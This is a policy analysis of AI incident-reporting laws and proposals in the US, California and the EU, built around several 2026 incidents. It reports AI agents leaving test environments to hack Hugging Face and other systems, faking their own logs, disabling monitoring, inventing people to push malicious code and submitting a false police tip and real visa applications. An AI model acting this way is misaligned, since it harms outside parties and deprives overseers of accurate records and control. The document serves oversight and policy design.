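| Internal testing | No general exemption, but the event must meet the trigger | As in California | Disputed, because the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

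California's definition of a reportable incident covers four kinds of event. The first is someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights, if this causes death or bodily injury. The second is a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

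New York's law and Illinois' SB 315 shorten the deadline but keep essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta say no breakout so far has clearly met it. The hypothetical coding agent's actions would probably not meet it either, since it only deleted a supplier's files. A firm in California could lawfully decline to report an event that the federal agencies would plainly call a control incident.

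The European definition is wider, because serious harm to property or infrastructure is enough to meet it. It is unclear whether the definition covers a break-in that destroys nothing. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance is not binding.

The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives more precise deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. One reason to allow less time for a breach than for a death is that a breach may still be spreading, and an early warning could help the next victim.

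All of these deadlines depend on when the clock starts. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Anthropic detected it only in late September and told the police in early October. The report was fairly prompt if measured from detection, but the police, who complained of a delay of about two months, were counting from a much earlier date. A law could require firms to state when an incident happened, when they detected it and when they reported it, which would at least expose slow detection.

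The American penalties are also small. California's applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation cannot exceed 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A company that expected to lose a large contract by reporting an incident might rationally prefer the fine. As a share of revenue, the European maximum is at least 15 times as high.

### The White House's demand

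In October 2026 the Trump administration asked AI companies for more than any of these laws do. Anthropic had disclosed that a model in testing submitted visa applications to a real State Department website. In response, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

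Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Yet the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Instead, it gave Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research and engineering, the job of building a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system would cover more than control incidents, since a jailbreak is something a person does to a model.

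The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 12 November Michael had described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The finished process had not appeared by early December. None of the deadlines that Stan lists under the companies' September accord concerns incident reporting.

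A White House memo dated 7 December may help a little. It gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats, partly by easing the legal liability that reporting can bring (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). The memo covers incidents that companies have no duty to disclose, but its subject is cyber threats, so it may not help a firm whose agent made an unauthorised payment without hacking anyone.

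Until Michael's process is ready, developers face a demand for immediate disclosure without a public definition of what to disclose. They could cautiously report everything, or save effort by reporting only what the press is likely to find. The government can put pressure on firms through contracts and export controls, but those would be clumsy ways to punish a late report. Even a one-page interim rule that defined what to report, set a deadline and gave an address for reports would be an improvement.

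### Compulsory or voluntary reporting

Supporters of voluntary reporting can point to aviation, where a promise of confidentiality has produced far more information than a legal requirement could have. A government can also set up a voluntary scheme in weeks and change it whenever AI agents start failing in new ways. Mandatory reporting may even leave less to report, because firms that expect their documents to be used in court sometimes keep fewer of them.

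But AI developers seem to resemble the railway companies more than pilots. Wei and Heim observe that developers compete hard, have been reluctant to share technical information, and have almost none of the labour unions that help run some of the FAA's schemes. The aviation system also takes reports from individuals about their own mistakes, whereas responsibility for a control incident usually lies with a company, which has to consider its lawyers and investors.

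The events of 2026 also count against relying on firms to report incidents voluntarily. Constantin writes that firms often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, makes a similar point about how the public learned of them. These are only the cases outsiders know about, so the full record may be worse.

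Mandatory reporting can improve firms' conduct as well as supply information. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that American laws requiring firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent, possibly because firms became more careful. AI developers might respond in the same way, since they control most of the precautions that matter, but this is a guess.

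It is probably best to require developers to report serious control incidents and let them report everything else voluntarily. GovAI would also require reports of near misses, while the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, would leave most of them to voluntary sharing. A compromise would be to require firms to log near misses and tell the authority each quarter how many of each kind they had. The authority could then ask about any that looked important, and would notice if a large developer reported none.

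### A broad or a narrow threshold

One argument for a narrow threshold is that it limits the number of reports. Suppose each of five developers had ten harmful incidents a year and near misses were 300 times as common, the top of the medical range. The authority would receive 15,000 reports of near misses a year, about 60 every working day. An institute with 20 experts could do little except read them. Narrow rules based on death or injury are also easier for firms to follow and courts to enforce.

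However, a narrow threshold can exclude incidents that should be reported. The American state laws were written for catastrophes, so they can fail to cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone. The first event that clearly meets their threshold may be one that a reporting system should have helped to prevent.

Thresholds based on harm also suit AI agents poorly because whether an agent causes harm can depend on luck. The coding agent behaves the same way whether or not the supplier's password has expired, and its developer has the same problem to fix. Yet such a threshold might require a report in only one of the two cases.

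A threshold based on what the agent did would treat both events alike. The federal definition of a control incident takes this approach, but it would be too loose as a legal trigger. "Significant" is doing most of the work in it, and the operator's limits can be implicit, so a firm could argue about almost any case. Wei and Heim mention lists of reportable events as one alternative. For agents, a short list might include:

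- reaching a computer outside the permitted environment;
- using a password or account that the operator did not provide;
- disabling or misleading a monitor;
- copying model weights, or trying to;
- spending money, or contacting outsiders, without permission.

A list of reportable incidents will miss those nobody foresaw, so it needs a general clause at the end and a date for review. It should also cover failed attempts at the more dangerous incidents. It must apply during training, testing and internal use, as GovAI recommends, because a firm may run its most capable agents internally for months before anyone outside sees them.

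Reporting in two stages would make a broader threshold more manageable. The firm would send a short notice within a day or two, saying what happened, whose systems were involved and whether the danger was over. A full account would follow the investigation. Wei and Heim suggest something like this for severe incidents because it lets the government decide early whether it needs to respond. It also removes a common excuse for delay, that the firm does not yet know the cause.

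### Who should receive the reports

An AI safety institute can do the most with a technical report, because it can test other developers' models for the same failure. Firms may also trust it more if it has no power to punish them, as airline staff trust NASA with safety reports. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, and that other agencies have less reason to avoid them.

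This argument holds only if the institute is separate from the people who can punish firms, but the US center's staff now report to the White House. A developer would have to assume that anything it told the center in confidence might reach the officials who can ask it to delay its next release.

A regulator is the natural recipient of compulsory reports, because somebody has to notice and act when a firm fails to file one. In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, regulators generally run the compulsory systems. A regulator can also order a firm to fix a reported problem. The drawback is that firms will be more guarded about what they tell a regulator.

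The cybersecurity agency is best placed to handle reports of an AI agent breaking into somebody else's computers. It may already know the victim, and it has experience of containing attacks. It is less well suited to cases where an agent makes unauthorised payments or deceives its own developer, as neither necessarily involves hacking. Its staff may also look for an outside attacker to shut out when the firm's own product is responsible.

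Michael's process makes the Pentagon another candidate, at least for designing the reporting system. The Pentagon buys AI systems and has been in a long court fight with Anthropic, so Anthropic, one of the main companies expected to report, has good reason to be wary of it. The administration could reduce the problem by having Michael's office design the system and another agency run it.

Firms should not have to choose among these bodies during an emergency, or file the same facts several times. One model is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, a single point of contact that takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then sends each one to the agencies that need it. An AI version could send every report to the institute, reports of attacks on outside systems to the cybersecurity agency, and reports that met the legal threshold to the regulator.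 Because a firm will write its report for the recipient it fears most, the law would have to say what each recipient may do with the information.

The institute would be a poor choice to run that single point of contact, even though it would make the most use of the reports. Keeping the desk staffed day and night takes about five people, which is a quarter of an institute with 20 experts. A national cybersecurity agency that already runs such a desk could add AI incidents to it at much lower cost, as long as its night staff knew whom to call at the institute.

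## How the reporting rules handled the incidents of 2026

In four fairly well documented incidents between May and August 2026, AI agents under test acted on real people or organisations. No law clearly required anyone to report any of them. The public knows about them mostly because OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute chose to disclose them.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In June and July, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test when some of the agents got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help them do well on the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a place where they could leave one another messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, which OpenAI would need to work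 out what they had done.

OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, before the July breach. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the European authorities. OpenAI also published its own account. By 10 August, a California Assembly committee was holding a hearing on the breach.

### The false tip and the visa applications

Both of Anthropic's incidents involved a model submitting a form on a real government website. In one, the company had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it already sells, to make up small tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description.

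Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". But the model gave the police false evidence about a killing, and most people would think the rule against that too obvious to write down.

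The tip did no known harm, because the website's system marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them, according to an Associated Press report (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026) and told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

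In the other incident, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer explains that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) dates one of them to May and the other 19 to August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

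Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published an account of both incidents the next day in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also said that it had briefed the White House. The police and the State Department confirmed that they were involved, so readers could work out which agencies Anthropic meant.

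### The UK institute's own incident

The UK institute (AISI) gave agents a simulated computer network to break into. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but it admitted that several cases came close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being alert.

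Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of the 43 runs in which the institute tested it, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so these rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it did both to see the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

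On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. The institute notified GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, and contacted others affected. It published its account on 4 August. Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) confirms that date.

### Slow detection and slow reporting

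| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | Irregular activity noticed in May | Date unclear | EU told, date unclear | By 10 August |
| False tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Police on 7 October; White House by 9 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Date unclear | 8 October | State Department on 8 October; White House by 9 October | 9 October |
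| UK institute | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | Already part of government | 4 August |

The false tip is the easiest case to measure. Anthropic took 81 days to admit to the police that the tip was false, and for the first 72 it did not know about the tip. Publication came two days after the admission. The remaining nine days were a long time to leave a false witness statement with a police force, but slow detection accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the delay.

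A reporting deadline does little about that. If California's 15-day deadline had applied and run from detection, Anthropic could have waited until 13 October, 87 days after the event and six days later than it actually told the police. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 1 October, but the police would still have waited about 75 days.

Anthropic took even longer to report the first visa application. The State Department heard about it 130 to 160 days after the model filed it, depending on the day in May, and about the August applications after 38 to 68 days. News reports do not give the date Anthropic found the applications, so it is unclear how much of the delay came before it found them and how much came after. The 19 applications in August suggest that nobody had noticed the one in May, or that whoever noticed it did not fix the cause. Noticing the first application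 and fixing its cause would probably have prevented the rest.

The UK institute detected its incident within three days and published a week later, the best record of the four. This was partly luck, because no one was watching the test as it ran and the institute's general security monitoring picked up the traffic. If the agent had used a less conspicuous route to the internet, the delay might have been closer to Anthropic's.

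OpenAI's problem at Hugging Face was different again, because the company had a warning in May, before the breach. Outsiders can't easily judge whether that warning was clear enough to act on, but what happened between May and July still matters more to a regulator than the number of days between the breach and the announcement.

Some of the year's other incidents show how long detection can take even when a firm is looking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. It discovered the omission in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so the review helped to uncover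 the incident before the reviewers had read the files.

OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia was a clearer example of slow reporting. OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A short first notice followed by a full report would have solved almost all of the problem in this case.

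### Whether anyone had to report

The next table applies the legal triggers to the four incidents. Apart from the California officials' finding on Hugging Face, the answers are interpretations of the rules, not rulings by any authority. The answers would be much the same under the New York and Illinois laws as under California's.

| Incident | California | European Union | Federal definition of a control incident (voluntary) |
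|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, officials said | Disputed; within five days if it was a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |
| False tip | No, because nobody was hurt | Probably not | Probably |
| Visa applications | No, for the same reason | Probably not | Yes |
| UK institute | No; the duty also falls on developers | Probably not, since the attempts failed | Probably |

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's reports, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, concluded that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. If almost nothing is reportable, the office cannot tell from a lack of reports whether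 companies are obeying the law.

Snow's reading seems right for most of the definition, because nobody died or was injured. The closest fit is the category for models that deceive their developer, since the agents faked parts of their logs. That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but a test of hacking skills is arguably not one of those. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company's lawyers could contest that for months, while the law allows only 15 days for a report.

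California lawmakers chose the narrow threshold. A California Assembly analysis of the bill lists amendments that limited some reportable incidents to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reported that lawmakers had also limited the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill at the time also covered potential harm. New York later adopted essentially the same definition as California.

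State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this, and nobody can test the claim now. But SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have helped whether or not the breach was reportable.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 53. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had asked the state to strengthen the law. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

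The law's purpose supports a lower threshold, because a rule meant to gather evidence is not working well if it leaves out the best evidence of the year. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks, so that governments need not choose between regulating too early and too late. The report also says that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

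In Europe the breach led to a report, though it may not have met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. The European system did better than the Californian one, mainly because the AI Office had a report to examine and the power to ask further questions about it.

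The White House demanded immediate disclosure only after all four incidents had happened. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the demand on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report. Aydogan adds that the White House called disclosure a national security obligation but named no penalty for ignoring it. Anthropic's nine days in the Philadelphia case were too slow by the standard of immediate disclosure. The UK institute's week might also have been too slow if the demand had covered foreign governments.

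### When the institute is the source

AI reporting laws mostly assume that the developer is running the model. In the UK case, a government institute was running it, with the developers' safeguards switched off at its request. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have watched the test as closely as the institute could, but the institute is not a developer under California's law or the EU's.

Other outside testers have been involved in incidents too. All four break-ins that Anthropic assessed happened in tests built by the same partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, only when a newspaper asked. Whoever is operating the agent should therefore be required to report incidents and to tell the developer. Otherwise a developer could move its riskiest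 tests to a contractor and have fewer incidents to report.

The institute's incident also suggests that testing can itself create risks. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator has to remove some of the protections that ordinary users get, so a national institute may run models in more dangerous conditions than almost anyone else. The institute acknowledged that it had once judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It now plans to require a reason each time it grants internet access, monitor tests as they run, and check that the intended solution to each task works. It is also searching its past tests for similar behaviour.

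The institute had to investigate itself first because only its staff could stop the test and read the records that morning. Its report is candid about the institute's mistakes. But the institute chose what to examine and publish, and it has an interest in making the episode look like a discovery about the models. The report tends to present the episode that way, calling it "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover".

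Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it would look better if the blame fell on the faulty task and the missing filters. It plans its own assessment of the transcripts. Both explanations are probably partly true, so neither organisation should make the final judgement.

The institute said in August that it intended to ask METR for an independent review and was still agreeing the scope. METR has the right skills and had already taken on a review of OpenAI's breach. But it works regularly with AI developers, and it would be reviewing the institute on terms the institute had helped set. The Cabinet Office would be a worse choice because it became responsible for the institute that same month.

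It would be better for the national cybersecurity agency to open the investigation and set its scope, then bring in METR or a similar group for questions about model behaviour. In Britain the agency would be the National Cyber Security Centre, which is also part of government but isn't responsible for the institute's work. The findings should go to a parliamentary committee as well as to ministers. The institute should agree all this in advance, because an organisation in the middle of an incident is badly placed to choose its own investigator.

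A public investigation would also protect the institute's relations with developers. The institute asks them to hand over models without safeguards and to be open about their failures, and it can hardly expect either if it will not accept the same scrutiny.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief, by Zaheed Kara, on 18 September 2026. Anthropic had not yet disclosed the visa applications and did not find the false tip until ten days later, so these two cases are a fair test of recommendations written without them in mind.

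| Recommendation | Cases it would probably have changed | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | All four, if the term covers harmless events that could have done harm | OpenAI might have had to report the activity it noticed in May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | All four | Developers could not argue that tests are exempt |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Hugging Face, UK institute | Investigators would not depend on permission from the body they were investigating |
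| Require more reliable attribution of agents | False tip, visa applications, UK institute | The police, the State Department or GitHub could have identified the source themselves |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Hugging Face | Investigators could check faked logs against protected copies |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Hugging Face, perhaps the visa applications | Firms would have less reason to wait for their lawyers |
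| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Hugging Face, visa applications | Other developers would learn from the failure sooner |

The two recommendations that widen the scope, to near misses and to tests, would have made the most difference, especially together. All four incidents happened during tests, so adding near misses would not help much if tests were exempt. Covering tests while still requiring a death or an injury would not help much either.

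Mandatory investigation would have changed less than it might seem, because OpenAI voluntarily let outside investigators in and the institute planned to do the same. A requirement would have affected what the investigators could ask. GovAI points out that even the EU does not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

Attribution, which presumably means being able to tell whose agent took an action, is a good idea. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days. If the tip had carried a reliable sign of its origin, they could have found it without waiting for Anthropic to search its logs. But an agent that invents people, as one did in the UK test, may also hide such a sign, so the sign would have to be hard for the agent to remove.

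None of the seven recommendations directly requires firms to look for incidents, although slow detection caused most of the delay in the only case where the delay can be broken down precisely. A rule could require developers to regularly search the records of tests in which an agent might have had internet access, and to state how much they had searched. It should also cover outside testers. Better attribution and record-keeping would make these searches easier but would not ensure that firms carry them out.

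### Cost, over-reporting and vague thresholds

A duty to search would cost money, but Anthropic's experience suggests that a leading developer could afford it. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, roughly 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those, so software did most of the reading. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. A small firm would struggle with a similar search, so a law could limit the duty to the largest developers and to tests where the agent could reach the outside world.

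Outside investigations take more human time. Requiring one for the false tip would be excessive, because the police already had its text and Anthropic had published the basic facts. Limiting investigations to break-ins, deception of real people and interference with monitoring would cover the Hugging Face and UK incidents without occupying scarce experts with every misdirected form.

The worry about over-reporting is reasonable, but in these four cases the number of reports depends partly on how the authority counts incidents. The UK incident could produce 19 reports, one for each action, or ten, one for each run. The institute says the 19 actions were not separate incidents. The visa case could produce 20 reports or one. If the authority had asked for one report per underlying cause, including the number of occurrences, it would have received about four reports for everything in this section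 and could have read them in a morning.

Regulators would receive more reports if near misses counted. But the May activity at OpenAI is a strong argument against leaving most near misses to voluntary sharing, as the Frontier Model Forum prefers. A regulator might have ignored a report in May, but without one it had no chance to ask questions before July.

The hardest objection to answer is that the reporting thresholds are vague. In the case of the false tip, Anthropic's instructions did not forbid the model to submit forms, so a company that wanted to avoid reporting could say that the model had broken no rule. Anthropic instead listed the case among forms that the model submitted "when it should not have". Another company might judge the same facts differently, and the loose federal definition would not settle the matter.

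A list of reportable acts would settle most of this uncertainty. If it included contacting outsiders without permission and reaching a computer outside the permitted environment, it would cover the Hugging Face incident, the visa applications and the UK incident with little dispute. The false tip would still be doubtful, because the model had permission to use public web pages. Listing false statements to public authorities would remove that doubt, though lawmakers would have thought to include them only after such a case. The list would need regular additions, which is a fair criticism, but developers would at least know whether to report a current incident.

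A common duty to report would remove some of the advantage of keeping quiet. Firms that published early took a risk that quieter competitors avoided, as Anthropic found when its report prompted a White House demand the same day. All four incidents became public without a law requiring disclosure, which could suggest that no law is necessary. But Mission Local notes that Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed an earlier incident in May, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

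## Getting candid reports: confidentiality, legal protection and investigation

The details in an incident report that would most help other developers are often also the most useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. Hoefer lists what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. Requiring reports doesn't solve this, because a firm that fears a lawsuit can submit one that is on time and accurate but contains almost no information. A government that wants fuller reports has to offer some protection and decide how much accountability to give up in exchange.

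### What candour cost firms in late 2026

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws don't depend on the reporting threshold in SB 53, so OpenAI has to defend itself in court over a breach that, according to state officials, it did not have to report to them.

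Some of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. The company had said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, and the complaint cites this as a sign of "alarming gaps" in its safety and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also used OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026), OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents "over 80 times" during testing.

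A lawyer advising another developer might conclude that saying less is safer. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the full extent of the problem, so withholding information is risky too. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a list of publicly reported incidents, including the false tip that Anthropic had itself disclosed to the Philadelphia police.

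The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says that each runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Such demands help the government gather evidence for possible litigation. The agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

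It isn't clear that any of this has led firms to disclose less. Anthropic published its account of the false tip on 9 October, days after the FTC confirmed that it was investigating the company. But outsiders don't know which reports firms decide not to write, or which paragraphs lawyers remove.

### The protections a law can offer

Suppose the firm with the coding agent wants to tell the national institute that the firm's alarm failed twice in the month before the agent entered the supplier's server. A competitor, a journalist, a regulator and the supplier's lawyers might all want that information, and keeping it from each of them requires a different kind of protection.

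The institute can start by promising confidentiality, which should keep incident reports from competitors. A promise alone won't override a freedom-of-information request, so the law also has to exempt the reports from disclosure, as California's SB 53 does. An ordinary trade-secret exemption would be less reliable, because a safety failure such as a broken alarm is unlikely to count as a trade secret.

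A law can protect the firm by barring regulators from using the report in enforcement. The bar has to cover every agency that might obtain the report, since an institute can't make promises on behalf of the FTC or a state attorney general. It also doesn't bind foreign regulators, so a firm with full protection in the United States could still have to answer the same questions in the EU.

The supplier's lawyers are harder to deal with because their client has a real grievance. The 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure offers a compromise. It keeps the report, and any document the company created solely to prepare it, out of lawsuits, but the other side can still obtain the original logs and emails through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The supplier could still use those records to prove that the alarm had failed.

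Anonymity protects individual reporters well but does little to protect a frontier developer. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a useful account of a failure would often reveal whose model it was. Removing the company's name still makes the report harder to quote in a news story, but the company shouldn't rely on it to stay anonymous.

A government can also have a third party receive the reports, remove identifying details and pass on the rest. This keeps reporters' names from the people who can punish them. It works only if officials can't order the third party to hand over the names.

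### How the aviation system protects a pilot

The Aviation Safety Reporting System uses nearly all of these protections. It followed a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction. A United crew had made much the same mistake a few weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA, the aviation regulator, set up a reporting scheme in 1975, and NASA began receiving the reports the next year.

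A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude sends NASA a form with a strip for their name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the form and may call the pilot with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, return it to the pilot and put the rest, without identifying details, into their database. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from radar, the pilot can use the strip to prove they reported it.

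The FAA can still record a violation. But under its published policy, Advisory Circular 00-46, it waives the fine or the suspension of the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot reported within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

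A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the report itself as evidence unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still on them.

People who cite aviation as a model for AI tend to leave out these exceptions. The system protects people who report near misses and small errors, but not someone whose plane crashed. Under the same rules, reporting the irregular activity it noticed in May might have protected OpenAI, but reporting the July breach could not have. That seems about right, since a report in May could have helped prevent the breach.

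AI companies also have weaker incentives to report. A pilot could lose their licence and knows that radar may have recorded the mistake. A developer often holds the only record of what its agents did, so it may reasonably expect that nobody will find out. A safe harbour, meaning a rule that limits the legal consequences of reporting in good faith, is much less attractive to a firm that doesn't expect to be caught.

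### The 2015 Act and its uncertain future

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies. It lets them share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address an attack came from or a description of a software flaw, with one another and with the federal government. A company must first remove personal information that it knows has nothing to do with the threat. In return, the Act gives it several protections:

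- Nobody can sue the company for sharing information in the way the Act allows.
- Competitors can exchange this information without breaking antitrust law.
- Sharing it with the government does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege.
- The government does not have to release it under freedom-of-information laws.
- Federal and state authorities cannot use it to regulate or punish the company's lawful activities, although they can use it when writing cybersecurity rules.

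These rules protect the sharing of information but give a company no defence if its own security was careless. The firm with the coding agent could safely describe the flaw in the supplier's server and how the agent had exploited it. Its admission about the alarm most needed protection, but probably would not count as a threat indicator, so the Act would not cover it.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share intelligence on attacks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI needs. But he would update them to include, for example, distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a rival's outputs without permission.

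The Act was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. Its original ten-year authority ended in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it through temporary spending laws. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports gaps between these extensions. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the protections through 2035.

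The main obstacle to a long renewal of the Act is a condition set by Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it. He will support one only with an amendment, largely unrelated to cybersecurity, to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has two bills to extend the Act through fiscal 2035. One of them would also have protected companies retroactively for what they shared during the 2025 lapse.

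The Act still protects information that companies shared before a lapse, but a company that shares during one takes a risk. Daniel has not seen "too much change" among existing participants, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. An AI scheme would consist entirely of newcomers, so a government that wants one should give its legal protection a long first term, or at least make sure the protection doesn't expire during a budget dispute.

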